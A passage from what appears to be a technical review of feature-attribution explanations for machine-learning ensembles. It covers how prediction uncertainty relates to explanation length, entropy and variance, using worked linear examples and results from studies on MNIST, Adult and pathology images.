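H is 0.59 for a concentrated attribution with shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and ln 4, or 1.39, for an even attribution with four shares of 0.25. $e^H$ gives the equivalent number of equally important features, which is 1.8 for the first attribution and 4 for the second. The measure takes little compute once the attributions exist, but it ignores their signs and does not show whether the dominant features are enough to determine the predicted class.

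### Finding a subset-minimal explanation by deletion

The standard procedure fixes every feature at its actual value, then frees them one at a time. If the class is still guaranteed after a feature is freed, that feature stays free. Otherwise it goes back into the explanation.

Networks A and B give the same output, but A's largest weight is on the first feature and B's is on the second. The average of the two networks has weights (3, 3, 1, 1). In this example, the average predicts the positive class when its output is above zero, and a free feature can be −1 or +1.

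| Feature tested | Lowest possible output with this feature free | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 2 | stays free |
| 2 | −3 − 3 + 1 + 1 = −4 | fixed again |
| 3 | −3 + 3 − 1 + 1 = 0 | fixed again |
| 4 | −3 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 0 | fixed again |

The procedure returns features 2, 3 and 4. Testing the features in the opposite order frees features 4 and 3 and returns features 1 and 2. Both explanations are subset-minimal, and the first is longer only because of the test order. A common remedy is to first test the features that seem least important.

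The example also shows why one can't test each feature separately and then free all those that pass. Either feature 1 or feature 2 can be free while the other is fixed, but freeing both breaks the guarantee. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this problem by computing an upper bound on how much each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead over a competing class. They then free a group of features at once if its bounds add up to less than that lead.

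A single pass is enough for the strict version because fixing more features can never break a guarantee. If a feature cannot be removed while many others are fixed, it cannot be removed when fewer are. In the probabilistic version, fixing more features can break the guarantee. For a network with weights (3, 2, −2), fixing feature 1 preserves the positive class for three of the four combinations of the other two. Fixing feature 3 as well lowers the proportion to one half, because its value counts against the class. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, therefore settle for sets from which no single feature can be removed, although removing several together might still work. In earlier experiments they cite, 99.8% of such sets for decision trees were also subset-minimal.

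Each test can take a lot of computation. Sampling the free features can estimate the probability in the probabilistic version. Hoeffding's inequality shows that $N\ge\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ samples are enough for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 evaluations of the network for a single set of features.

Finding a minimum-size explanation is harder still. The 2018 algorithm proposes a small set of features and looks for an input that agrees with it but receives another class. If it finds one, the explanation must include at least one of the features that changed, so the algorithm next proposes the smallest set that meets every such requirement found so far. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that for ordinary neural networks the problem is NP-complete even when a fixed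 baseline replaces the removed features. It is believed to be harder if the class must stay the same under every replacement. Even guaranteeing an answer within a large factor of the minimum is intractable in general. For neural networks, researchers therefore mostly report the length of the explanation their procedure found, and a shorter one may exist.

### Whether disagreement makes explanations longer

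For a linear network whose features are −1 or +1, there is a simple condition for sufficiency. Let $c_j=w_jx_j$ be the contribution of feature j to the output $f(x)$. Freeing a feature with a positive contribution can lower the output by $2c_j$, because the contribution can change from $c_j$ to $-c_j$. Freeing a feature with a negative contribution costs nothing, since it is already at its worst value. The positive class is therefore safe if and only if

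$$\sum_{j\ \text{free}}\max(c_j,0)<\frac{f(x)}{2}.$$

A has an output of 8, so the freed contributions must add up to less than 4. Features 2, 3 and 4 contribute 3 in total, which leaves feature 1 as an explanation of length 1. For B, feature 2 alone is enough for the same reason. The average also has an output of 8, but once features 3 and 4 are free, neither of its two features with weight 3 can be freed, so its shortest explanation has length 2. An explanation that holds for both A and B also needs two features, because it must include feature 1 for A and feature 2 for B. The prediction variance is zero throughout.

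High prediction variance does not necessarily make the explanation longer. C's weights are half of A's and its output is 4, but feature 1 suffices for both models. A copy of A that subtracts 4 from its output also outputs 4, and it has the same attribution entropy as A under Integrated Gradients. But its freed contributions must now add up to less than 2, so its explanation needs three features.

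The next table compares three rules for replacing the removed features. The middle rule draws −1 or +1 at random and requires each network, or the average, to keep the class with a probability of at least 0.6.

| Explanation must hold for | Prediction variance | Length, removed features set to 0 | Length, random values | Length, any values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
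| Both A and B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both A and C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both A and the copy of A minus 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In these examples, disagreement never lengthens the explanation when the baseline is 0, but under the strictest rule it does in two of the three pairs, one with no prediction variance and one with a variance of 4. This is partly because the condition for sufficiency depends on how far the output is above the threshold and how the contributions are spread over the features, and prediction variance measures neither.

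An explanation that holds for every network also holds for their average, because an average of positive outputs is positive. The shortest explanation of the average is therefore never longer than the shortest one that holds for every network. But an explanation of an ensemble's average prediction can fail for some of its members. For example, features 2, 3 and 4 suffice for the average of A and B, but not for A, whose output falls to −2 if feature 1 changes.

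Averaging can even shorten explanations. Two networks with weights (3, 2, −2) and (3, −2, 2) both output 3 for the input (1, 1, 1), and the explanation for each needs two features. Their average has weights (3, 0, 0) because the second and third weights cancel, so its explanation needs only one feature. An explanation that holds for both networks needs all three.

Attribution entropy behaves similarly. It is 1.07 for both A and B but 1.26 for the average of their attributions. Bhatt and colleagues give an example in which two attributions, each concentrated on a different single feature, have zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. They were combining different explanation methods for one network, but the arithmetic is the same for different networks. If no feature's attribution changes sign between networks, averaging the attributions cannot reduce entropy below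 the average of the networks' entropies, weighted by each network's total absolute attribution. If signs do change, entropy can fall below that average, as it does for the two networks whose disagreement cancels, where it drops from 1.08 to 0.

### Measured lengths on images

In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) measured the trade-off between length and certainty on 50 MNIST images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Their classifier, an ensemble of boosted decision trees, distinguished 3s from 5s. For each image, they searched for the set of pixels, up to a maximum number, that best preserved the average prediction. They filled in the remaining pixels from a learned distribution of digit images, so the completed images resembled real digits.

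| Most pixels allowed | Estimated probability of the same class | Average log-odds for the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 3.11 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 3.75 |

Ten pixels were almost always enough to determine the class, but the log-odds kept rising with more pixels. A count based only on the class would not show that rise. Anchors, an older method, was set to reach a probability of 0.95 but reached only 0.66 under the same learned distribution. Wang and colleagues' method reached 0.86 with explanations of the same length. On census records with 11 features, certainty required 4.3 features on average, while two features were enough for an average probability of 0.95.

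Izza and colleagues found a similar reduction with neural networks. They trained binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are restricted to −1 and +1, to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, such as 0 and 8. They call these networks "BNNs", an abbreviation that often means Bayesian neural networks. Each classifier is a single network, so it has no prediction variance. Across seven pairs of digits, strict explanations averaged between 18.6 and 29.7 pixels. Requiring a probability of 0.99 instead of certainty reduced this to between 9.0 and 12.6 pixels. However, the shorter explanations took between 28 and 345 seconds on average, while the strict ones took about half a second.

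They also explained random forests on 17 tabular datasets with T = 0.95. The average explanation length fell from 21.5 features to 2.9 on radar data from the ionosphere, but only from 6.8 to 6.4 on an artificial parity task. In a parity task, changing any one of the relevant features flips the correct answer, so an explanation can leave little out.

The two MNIST experiments differ in what replaces the removed pixels. Izza and colleagues count every combination of black and white pixels equally, so nearly all of their altered images look like noise. Their explanation lengths therefore depend as much on how the networks classify noisy images as on how they classify digits.

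Bassan and colleagues show how much the replacement rule can matter. They trained a separate network for each rule, each with a second output that marks the features of a sufficient explanation. The training loss penalises wrong predictions, marked features that fail to preserve the class, and the number of marked features.

| Data | Replacement for the unmarked features | Features marked | Inputs that keep their class |
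|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | worst change found, up to 0.12 per pixel | 1.42% | 99.28% |
| MNIST | random pixel values | 0.65% | 99.11% |
| MNIST | zero | 23.69% | 96.52% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | worst change found, up to 0.12 | 12.99% | 90.43% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | worst change found, up to 0.12 | 0.46% | 80.88% |

On MNIST, the three rules give explanations of about 11, 5 and 186 pixels. Bassan and colleagues suggest that zeros produce the longest explanations because setting all the other pixels to one fixed value gives the network inputs unlike its training images. The short ImageNet explanations are less reliable than they look, since nearly a fifth of the images changed class in the test.

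Boumazouza and colleagues proved their guarantees instead of searching for failures. They let each free pixel change by up to 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. They compared VERIX+ with a version of it that started from the output of their own method. Both aim for subset-minimal explanations.

| Network | Average length, VERIX+ alone | Average length, with FAME |
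|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 224 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 114 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 333 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 322 |

These averages leave out images whose class could not change within the permitted range, since such images need no fixed pixels. Lengths for the same network differ by 5% to 29% depending on the procedure. A study of whether uncertain images have longer explanations would therefore have to use one procedure throughout, and even then a difference in length might partly reflect how well the procedure works on difficult images.

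### Texts, and inputs without a sufficient explanation

For text, Bassan and colleagues trained the same kind of self-explaining classifier on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. When a neutral placeholder replaced the unmarked words, the explanations covered 29% of a review and 39% of a sentence pair. With random words, they covered 50% and 54%. On MNIST, by contrast, random values gave the shortest explanations. Bassan and colleagues attribute the longer text explanations to the fact that random words can introduce the opposite sentiment, which makes them harder to withstand than placeholders.

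A weak penalty on length may also account for part of the 50% and 54% shares. In a separate MNIST test, the marked share approached 50% as the penalty was reduced towards zero, because the second output then hardly moved from its random starting state. Anchors marked only 1.1% of the words in the film reviews, but under random replacement its explanations preserved the class for 89% of reviews, compared with 96% for the longer explanations.

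Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) use a different definition in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, under which some texts have no sufficient explanation. An explanation is a continuous piece of a text, and it is sufficient only if every text that contains it has the same class. For example, if "great" is positive and "not great" is negative, even the whole text "great" is insufficient, because it also occurs in "not great". They prove that every input has a sufficient explanation exactly when no input is contained in another with a different class. Images of a fixed size and table rows always meet this condition, since one complete image cannot be part of another. Bassan and colleagues' text explanations also avoid the problem, because they replace words without changing the length of the text.

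Weinbauer and colleagues found such conflicts in nine of the ten datasets they examined, which included molecules and proteins. In SST-2, a set of film-review phrases, 21% of the examples occurred within an example of the other class, partly because the dataset includes fragments of its own sentences. Requiring an explanation to preserve the class with a given probability, rather than with certainty, does not always help, because for at least one phrase in SST-2 no explanation can do so with a probability above 86%. An average explanation length over such a dataset either leaves these inputs out or uses a weaker definition, and short, ambiguous texts may well be the ones on which networks disagree.

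None of these experiments compares explanation length with prediction variance. Izza and colleagues could have made this comparison with their random forests, since each forest is an ensemble, but they report only average lengths. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) comes closer by computing minimum-size explanations for linear classifiers that can decline to classify doubtful inputs. However, the doubt comes from a single classifier, so the explanations do not have to account for disagreement between networks. Attribution entropy is easier to compute for many inputs than explanation length, and experiments on tabular data have compared it between certain and uncertain predictions.

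## Ensembles of trees and small networks on tabular data

*Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* (Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) tests on tabular data whether explanations get worse where the members of an ensemble disagree. An anonymised case from an insurance company motivated the study. A data scientist had several random forests that predicted claims about equally well, and she discarded those whose SHAP explanations looked wrong to her and a domain expert. In some of them, a few past accidents appeared to lower a driver's risk. The model she kept ignored driving history. Once in use, it rated a higher proportion of new customers as low risk, and she withdrew it. She had never examined how uncertain the models' predictions were for customers without a known driving history.

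### Design of the study

Shaikhina and colleagues used three public datasets: Adult, which contains census records for predicting income; COMPAS, which concerns the risk that a defendant will reoffend; and a set of diagnostic data on breast tumours. For each dataset they trained one ensemble of gradient boosted trees and one of multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. Each member of the tree ensemble was a whole boosted model, itself made of many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The members of an ensemble differed in their starting state and in the random subset of the training data they received.

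They then explained the members' predictions for the test set, 20% of the records. For the boosted trees they used exact Shapley values, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP. For the perceptrons they used Integrated Gradients and a version of SmoothGrad that averages Integrated Gradients, instead of plain gradients, over noisy copies of the input.

They scored the explanations on five measures: explanation variance, attribution entropy (which they call "complexity"), completeness (which they call "efficiency"), monotonicity, and faithfulness. Monotonicity measures whether adding features in order of increasing importance changes the model's performance steadily. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions and the change in the prediction from replacing features with a baseline value.

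The study compares ordinary test points with a group it labels "out-of-distribution". Both groups come from the same test set, although the label usually means inputs from another source, such as records from a different country. A point belongs to the out-of-distribution group if its prediction variance is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. For example, if the quartiles are 0.001 and 0.003, the cutoff is 0.003 + 1.5 × 0.002 = 0.006. A point with a variance of 0.005 would count as ordinary, even though the models disagree more on it than on roughly three quarters of the test set.

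The same rule also applies to confidence, which for two classes is the distance of the average probability from 0.5. Points with unusually low confidence count as uncertain even if the models agree that the probability is close to 0.5, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of disagreement from that of ambiguity.

### Explanation variance on ordinary and uncertain points

These are the results for Adult, averaged over its 12 features and multiplied by 1,000.

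| Explainer | Models | Ordinary points | Uncertain points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | boosted trees | 0.07 | 0.39 | 5.5 |
| TreeSHAP | boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.44 | 5.4 |
| KernelSHAP | boosted trees | 0.19 | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | perceptrons | 20.0 | 46.5 | 2.3 |
| SmoothGrad | perceptrons | 20.35 | 19.97 | 0.98 |

If the Shapley values are in units of probability, the standard deviation of a typical feature's contribution across models is about 2 percentage points for the uncertain group and a little under 1 point for the ordinary group. The numbers for Integrated Gradients are much larger, but it explains different models, possibly on a different output scale, so they do not show that it is less stable.

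With exact Shapley values, the variance rose for all 12 features, by a factor ranging from 2.8 for marital status to 14 for country. With Integrated Gradients, it rose for 11 and fell slightly for marital status. With SmoothGrad, it rose for six and fell for six.

SmoothGrad explained the same perceptrons as Integrated Gradients, but its variance did not rise for uncertain points on Adult, so prediction variance does not determine whether explanation variance rises. Averaging over noisy copies hardly changed the variance for ordinary points there but more than halved it for uncertain ones. One possible reason is that the noisy copies of an uncertain point include many inputs on which the models agree. SmoothGrad's variance did rise on the other two datasets, though by a smaller factor than that of Integrated Gradients. On COMPAS, it rose from 0.81 to 1.51, compared with 1.56 to 6.20 for Integrated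 Gradients. On the breast cancer data, it rose from 0.22 to 0.55, compared with 0.01 to 0.87. The SHAP variances also rose on both datasets, but only from 0.00 to 0.01 or 0.02, and these figures are rounded too coarsely to show by what factor.

### How much of the rise follows from completeness

Some of this rise follows from completeness. The attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, so their variances plus twice their pairwise covariances add up to the variance of that difference. For exact Shapley values, the baseline output is an average over many records and probably varies little between models trained on the same population, so the variance of the difference should be close to the prediction variance V.

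For 12 features, completeness requires an average explanation variance of at least V/144. The average is V/12 if the attributions' shifts from model to model are uncorrelated, and larger if the shifts tend to cancel.

The average explanation variance measured for uncertain points was 0.00039. Completeness alone would require this value only if V were about 0.057, a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between models. That seems too large for boosted trees trained on subsets of the same large dataset. If the shifts were uncorrelated, V would be 0.0047, a standard deviation of 7 points, which is more plausible. So completeness alone probably doesn't explain this variance.

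The higher V of the uncertain points may still explain most of the difference between the groups. If their attributions are correlated across models in the same way as those of ordinary points and all vary proportionally more, explanation variance must rise by the same factor as V. Shaikhina and colleagues selected the uncertain points largely for their high V, so a fivefold rise in explanation variance would be unsurprising if V was also five times as high.

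Dividing each point's summed explanation variance by the variance of its gap would give a more informative comparison. The ratio is 1/12 if all attributions shift equally, 1 if the shifts are uncorrelated, and more than 1 if increases in some attributions tend to offset decreases in others. A higher ratio for uncertain points would mean that their explanations are less stable than the spread of their predictions implies. Shaikhina and colleagues compare only the explanation variances, so their results don't show whether the ratio is higher for these points.

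The argument also requires the attributions to add up in practice, which the efficiency score measures. Exact Shapley values and KernelSHAP scored 1.00 throughout. TreeSHAP's score on COMPAS fell from 0.98 for ordinary points to 0.86 for uncertain ones. The standard deviations match those of a pass-or-fail score, so about one in seven explanations of uncertain points probably did not add up. For those explanations, the relation between the two variances is not exact.

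### Larger attributions and less stable ones

Raw variance also depends on the size of the attributions. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) criticise its use as an uncertainty score, giving an example of five perceptrons trained on an artificial regression task. These are the SHAP values for one input, with the relative spread added (the standard deviation divided by the size of the average attribution).

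| Feature | Average attribution | Variance across the five networks | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.65 | 0.46 | 15% |
| 1 | 3.90 | 0.34 | 15% |
| 3 | 2.23 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 4 | −0.15 | 0.12 | 231% |

The attributions of feature 2 have more than four times the variance of those of feature 3, although their relative spread is practically equal. Feature 4, which has no effect in the true function, has a low variance because its attributions are small. Features 1 and 2 have the highest variances, yet both rank above the other two features in all five networks. The rankings differ only in the order of features 1 and 2, which is reversed in one network, the one with the second-lowest test error. The function and the input are symmetric in these two features, so neither should rank higher. Laberge and colleagues conclude that variance is too pessimistic a measure. They propose to call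 one feature more important than another only if it ranks higher in every model that fits well enough.

Variance grows with the square of the attributions' size, so larger attributions alone could explain the result for exact Shapley values on Adult if those of uncertain points were about 2.3 times as large as those of ordinary points. The attributions can't all be larger by the same factor, since the variance rose 2.8-fold for one feature and 14-fold for another. But the uncertain group may contain more people with unusual values. The variance for country and capital loss rose more than tenfold, and a person with a rare country of origin or a large capital loss probably gets larger attributions for those features in every model.

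Some examples in the study's appendix are consistent with this. For two people who were similar apart from age, the distribution of Shapley values across models differed for age but was roughly the same for the other features. For two people who differed in race, the distribution differed for race and occupation.

A rank correlation between the members' explanations would have removed the effect of overall size. Mikriukov and colleagues use rank correlations in their 2026 experiments on tabular data, but they use them to measure input stability.

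### Entropy, monotonicity and faithfulness

The other measures changed much less than explanation variance. Each cell gives the average for ordinary points and then for uncertain points on Adult.

| Explainer | Attribution entropy | Monotonicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.88, 1.96 | 0.88, 0.85 | 0.00, −0.01 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.90, 1.96 | 0.88, 0.85 | 0.00, −0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.81, 1.85 | 0.89, 0.82 | 0.00, 0.00 |
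| Integrated Gradients | 1.53, 1.55 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.92, 1.98 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.00, −0.02 |

On Adult, the rise in entropy for exact Shapley values is equivalent to going from 6.6 equally important features to 7.1. Shaikhina and colleagues report that the increase is statistically significant for every explainer, but the dataset is large enough to make even small differences significant. The standard deviation among ordinary points is 0.22, nearly three times the difference between the groups. On COMPAS, the entropy of exact Shapley values is 1.37 in both groups, and the largest change for any explainer is KernelSHAP's rise from 0.95 to 1.10. On the breast cancer data, entropy changes by no more than 0.03 for any explainer.

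Across the three datasets, however, entropy was consistently higher for uncertain points, in 12 of 14 comparisons, and equal to two decimal places in the other two. Explanations of uncertain predictions therefore seem to spread over slightly more features, but few readers would notice the difference.

These scores are averages over the individual models' explanations. Averaging attributions can raise their entropy, so the effect on length could be larger for an ensemble than for its members, but the study does not measure the effect for ensembles.

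In the appendix, Shaikhina and colleagues also use exact Shapley values to plot entropy against confidence for the boosted trees on Adult and COMPAS, and report that entropy falls as confidence rises. This result concerns confidence, not prediction variance.

The faithfulness scores in Shaikhina and colleagues' paper hardly support the abstract's claim that explanation quality is much poorer for uncertain points. On Adult, the decline was statistically significant for exact Shapley values, TreeSHAP and SmoothGrad, but the averages moved by no more than 0.02. On the other datasets, the averages for the SHAP methods became slightly more negative. The average for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.00 to −0.11 on COMPAS but rose from −0.02 to 0.01 on the breast cancer data, and the average for SmoothGrad rose on both.

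The scores for ordinary points are also a problem. A correlation of zero would mean that the attributions are unrelated to the effect of removing features, even where the models agree. For a linear model explained by exact Shapley values, the correlation should be 1 if the removed features take the baseline values used in the explanation. Boosted trees are not linear, but an average of zero for all five explainers is more likely due to a flaw in the measure than to explanations that are unrelated to their models. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful.

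### Explaining the average model

An ensemble usually outputs the average of its members' predictions. Shaikhina and colleagues prove that the Shapley values of this average are the averages of the members' Shapley values:

$$\phi_j(\bar f,x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_j(f_t,x),\qquad \bar f(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x).$$

The proof starts from v(S), a model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The averaged model's v(S) is the average of its members' v(S), because the order of averaging over models and missing features doesn't matter. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between these terms, with the same weights for every model, so the averaged model's Shapley values are also the average of its members' Shapley values. For ensembles of 10 to 100 perceptrons, the two agreed to five decimal places. Laberge and colleagues note that the equality holds for any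 attribution that is linear in the model. It fails if the ensemble averages probabilities while the explanations describe log-odds.

Explaining the averaged model gives the same attributions but doesn't show how much they vary between members, so measuring the explanation variance requires explaining each member separately. Shaikhina and colleagues examined how many members are needed. In the main text, they find little improvement beyond 60 models for one feature of the Adult dataset, years in education. In the appendix, the estimates for most features appear to settle by 50 models when each is trained on half the data.

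Even then, the estimate for an individual input is rough. If a feature's attributions follow a normal distribution across $T$ models, the relative standard error of their variance is $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$, which is 26% for 30 models, 18% for 60 and 14% for 100. This is accurate enough to detect a fivefold difference between two inputs, but a 20% difference is hard to distinguish from chance.

The share of the data that each model receives mattered more than the number of models. For most features, the estimates stabilized once the share exceeded one half, though those for marital status and capital loss remained erratic. But a larger share makes the models more alike. If each model trains on 90% of the records, any two have about 90% of their training records in common, and much of the remaining variation comes from the starting state. A stable estimate at a high share may therefore describe a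 narrower set of models, so the explanation variance of a data point depends partly on the share chosen.

### An illustration with handwritten digits

The appendix also shows LIME and KernelSHAP explanations of a Bayesian neural network's classifications of MNIST digits. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) contains nearly the same text and images and gives the details. The network's predictions average over 300 sets of weights drawn during one long training run. One set of images covers digits classified with high confidence, and another covers ten digits whose predictive entropy exceeds 0.5. Each digit has one explanation from each method for each of its three most likely classes.

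The images show what the explanations look like but don't measure their stability, because they don't compare explanations from different sets of weights. Selecting digits by predictive entropy also includes digits for which every sampled network's prediction is uncertain. Both papers mention that versions of SHAP that use a network's internal signals gave very noisy explanations for these networks. They conjecture that disagreement between the sets of weights causes the noise, but neither tests this.

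### Whether to leave uncertain predictions unexplained

In their discussion, Shaikhina and colleagues give two pieces of advice that are hard to reconcile. They strongly suggest not using existing attribution methods on samples where a model is uncertain, but a few sentences later they recommend reporting the uncertainty of the explanation instead of leaving the explanation out.

The results support the second recommendation better. Only explanation variance changes much, which is a reason to distrust an explanation when the goal is to learn something that holds beyond a single model, such as which circumstances raise the risk of an accident. It does not show that the explanation misdescribes the model it was computed for. A person rejected by that model can still use an accurate account of the decision, even if the reasons would be different for a retrained model.

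Averaging attributions across members can also reduce the instability. If the members are independent draws from the same training procedure and data, the variance of their average attribution is a single member's variance divided by the number of members. For exact Shapley values on Adult, averaging six models would give a variance of about 0.065 for uncertain points (again multiplied by 1,000), slightly less than the 0.07 for a single model on ordinary points. The average explanation is stable under retraining, but it describes the averaged model and may hide that the members rely on different features.

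When a prediction is uncertain, Antorán and colleagues suggest explaining the uncertainty itself. They argue that such a prediction may depend heavily on accidents of training, such as the starting weights, and that its explanation will then reflect these accidents too. Their method, CLUE, looks for a small change to the input that would make the network's prediction certain. To keep the changed input realistic, it searches among the outputs of a second network trained to generate plausible data.

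In a user study on tabular data, people predicted whether the network would be uncertain about new records. They were right 82% of the time with CLUE and 62% with a random baseline. The advantage came from records where the network was certain (71% against 31%), while on uncertain records people did slightly worse with CLUE (96% against 100%). The study did not include LIME or SHAP, so it doesn't show whether withholding an ordinary attribution would help people when a prediction is uncertain.

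## Image classifiers sampled from a weight distribution

Researchers who study explanations often draw many networks from a distribution over the weights of one trained network instead of training an ensemble of image classifiers. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), Bykov, Müller and colleagues computed a heat map for each sampled network and used the differences between the heat maps to show which parts of an explanation are uncertain. Bykov and colleagues extended the method in 2021, and a journal published a revised version in 2025.

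### From sampled weights to a set of heat maps

The method draws weights from an approximate posterior. The simplest choice is Monte Carlo dropout, which requires no retraining if the network already has dropout layers. The 2020 experiments all use it. In 2021, Bykov and colleagues also used a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights and wider in directions where a change hardly raises the loss. For comparison, they trained 100 networks separately.

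These studies typically draw 100 networks from the weight distribution for each image and compute a heat map for each network with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method is deterministic, so the heat maps for an image differ only because the networks' weights differ.

The simplest summary is the mean of the heat maps. For gradients, Integrated Gradients and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, this mean equals the heat map of the average prediction, for the same reason that an ensemble's Shapley values are the averages of its members' values. One can therefore process the networks one at a time, which saves memory.

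To show more of the variation, Bykov and colleagues sort each pixel's 100 attributions and take a percentile, such as the 5th. If this value is positive, the pixel counts in favour of the class in about 95% of the networks. They call the 5th-percentile map the "intersection" and the 95th-percentile map the "union", because the second includes pixels that matter in only a few networks.

They also sort the heat maps into clusters. They shrink each map by averaging neighbouring pixels, link it to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many internal links and few links to other groups. Each completely separate group adds an eigenvalue of zero to a matrix built from the links, and each nearly separate group adds one close to zero, so they can estimate the number of clusters by counting the small eigenvalues. Each cluster's average map represents one way of reaching the prediction,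 and the cluster's share of the 100 maps indicates how common that way is.

The constructed networks A, with weights (5, 1, 1, 1), and B, with weights (1, 5, 1, 1), show how these summaries differ. Suppose 50 of the 100 sampled networks equal A and 50 equal B.

| Summary | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 5th percentile | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
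| 95th percentile | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| First cluster (50%) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Second cluster (50%) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Every network outputs 8, but the percentile maps add up to 4 and 12, so they lack completeness. They also don't describe any of the networks, and only the clusters recover A and B. The 5th percentile map makes all four features look equally important, although each network relies mainly on one, and the 95th percentile map suggests a network that relies heavily on two.

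### Different strategies within one posterior

Bykov and colleagues applied the clustering to an image of trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing. They used a small convolutional network with dropout and took the absolute values of its gradients as explanations. The heat maps fell into seven clusters, whose averages emphasised different parts of the trousers.

In the 2021 abstract, Bykov and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks implicitly use several different prediction strategies. In the 2025 abstract, they say only that the diversity of the heat maps offers a way to explore how the reasons for a prediction may vary. The second wording fits the evidence better, because the seven clusters come from one image and a clustering algorithm can divide even a continuous range of heat maps into groups. Some of the variety may also come directly from dropout,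 which in this network switched off half of the units or feature maps in certain layers on each pass.

Clusters could be used to connect the two kinds of variance. Let $s_c$ be the share of sampled networks in cluster c, $\bar p_c$ their average probability and $V_c$ the prediction variance among them. Then

$$V(x)=\sum_c s_c\,(\bar p_c-\bar p)^2+\sum_c s_c\,V_c .$$

The first term is the part of the prediction variance that comes from differences between strategies. It is zero for A and B because both strategies give the same output. Bykov and colleagues don't report the average prediction for each cluster, so we can't tell whether the networks that emphasised different parts of the trousers also differed in confidence.

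In another experiment, a classifier trained on the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs had learned to recognise horses partly by a watermark that often appears on horse pictures. The watermark was still strongly positive in the 5th-percentile map, so about 95% of the sampled networks relied on it. They probably did so because they all came from the same trained network. Low explanation variance therefore doesn't mean that a classifier relies on sensible features, and it may only reflect how similar the sampled networks are.

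### Where the heat maps vary

To test whether the summaries find the right part of an image, Bykov and colleagues placed MNIST digits on random photographic backgrounds. Only the digit determines the correct class, and the digit area covers about a quarter of the image. For each of 10,000 test images, they computed 100 heat maps and two scores. The first is the probability that a random digit pixel has a higher attribution than a random background pixel (the area under the ROC curve). The second is the share of all positive attribution that lies on the digit. Each cell below gives the first score and then the second.

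| Summary of the heat maps | Separately trained networks | Laplace approximation | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Single network with the mean weights | – | 0.54, 0.85 | 0.53, 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.50, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.85 | 0.51, 0.91 |
| 5th percentile | 0.16, 1.00 | 0.15, 0.78 | 0.17, 0.99 |
| 95th percentile | 0.88, 0.77 | 0.86, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.87 |

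Averaging the heat maps hardly changes either score compared with a single network, whereas taking a percentile changes both a great deal. With separately trained networks, practically all the positive attribution in the 5th-percentile map lies on the digit, but a digit pixel outranks a background pixel only 16% of the time. Bykov and colleagues say this figure is low because the map does not cover the digit with positive attributions, but that alone would give a score near 0.5. A score of 0.16 means that digit pixels usually have lower values than background pixels.

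This is probably because the attributions vary most on the digit. Its pixels tend to have both the lowest 5th percentiles and the highest 95th percentiles, while background pixels stay closer to zero in every network. Laberge and colleagues found the same scale problem in tabular data, where features with large attributions also had large variances. A heat map of explanation variance may therefore highlight the object, even though the object is important to every network's prediction.

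The Laplace approximation has a lower share for the 5th percentile, 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The share would have about these values if it were 1 for nearly four fifths of the images and 0 for the rest. Perhaps no pixel in the rest had positive attributions in 95% of the networks.

The 2020 version used a different test, pixel-flipping, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with random values and records how fast the score for the true class falls. On 1,000 MNIST images and 300 ImageNet photographs, the 5th-percentile heat map was better than an ordinary one at finding the most important pixels, but worse at finding moderately important ones. Its advantage was clearest over roughly the first 12% of pixels. This is consistent with the digit experiment, since the 5th percentile keeps a few pixels that nearly all the networks rely on and ranks many other relevant pixels at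 the bottom.

For the pathology experiment, Bykov and colleagues used 22,302 image patches from 200 lung cancer cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Their network, which used dropout, separated cancerous from non-cancerous patches with 87% accuracy. Pathologists had marked the cancer cells in the cancerous patches, and the team measured whether the heat maps ranked those cells above the rest of the tissue.

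| Summary | Area under the ROC curve |
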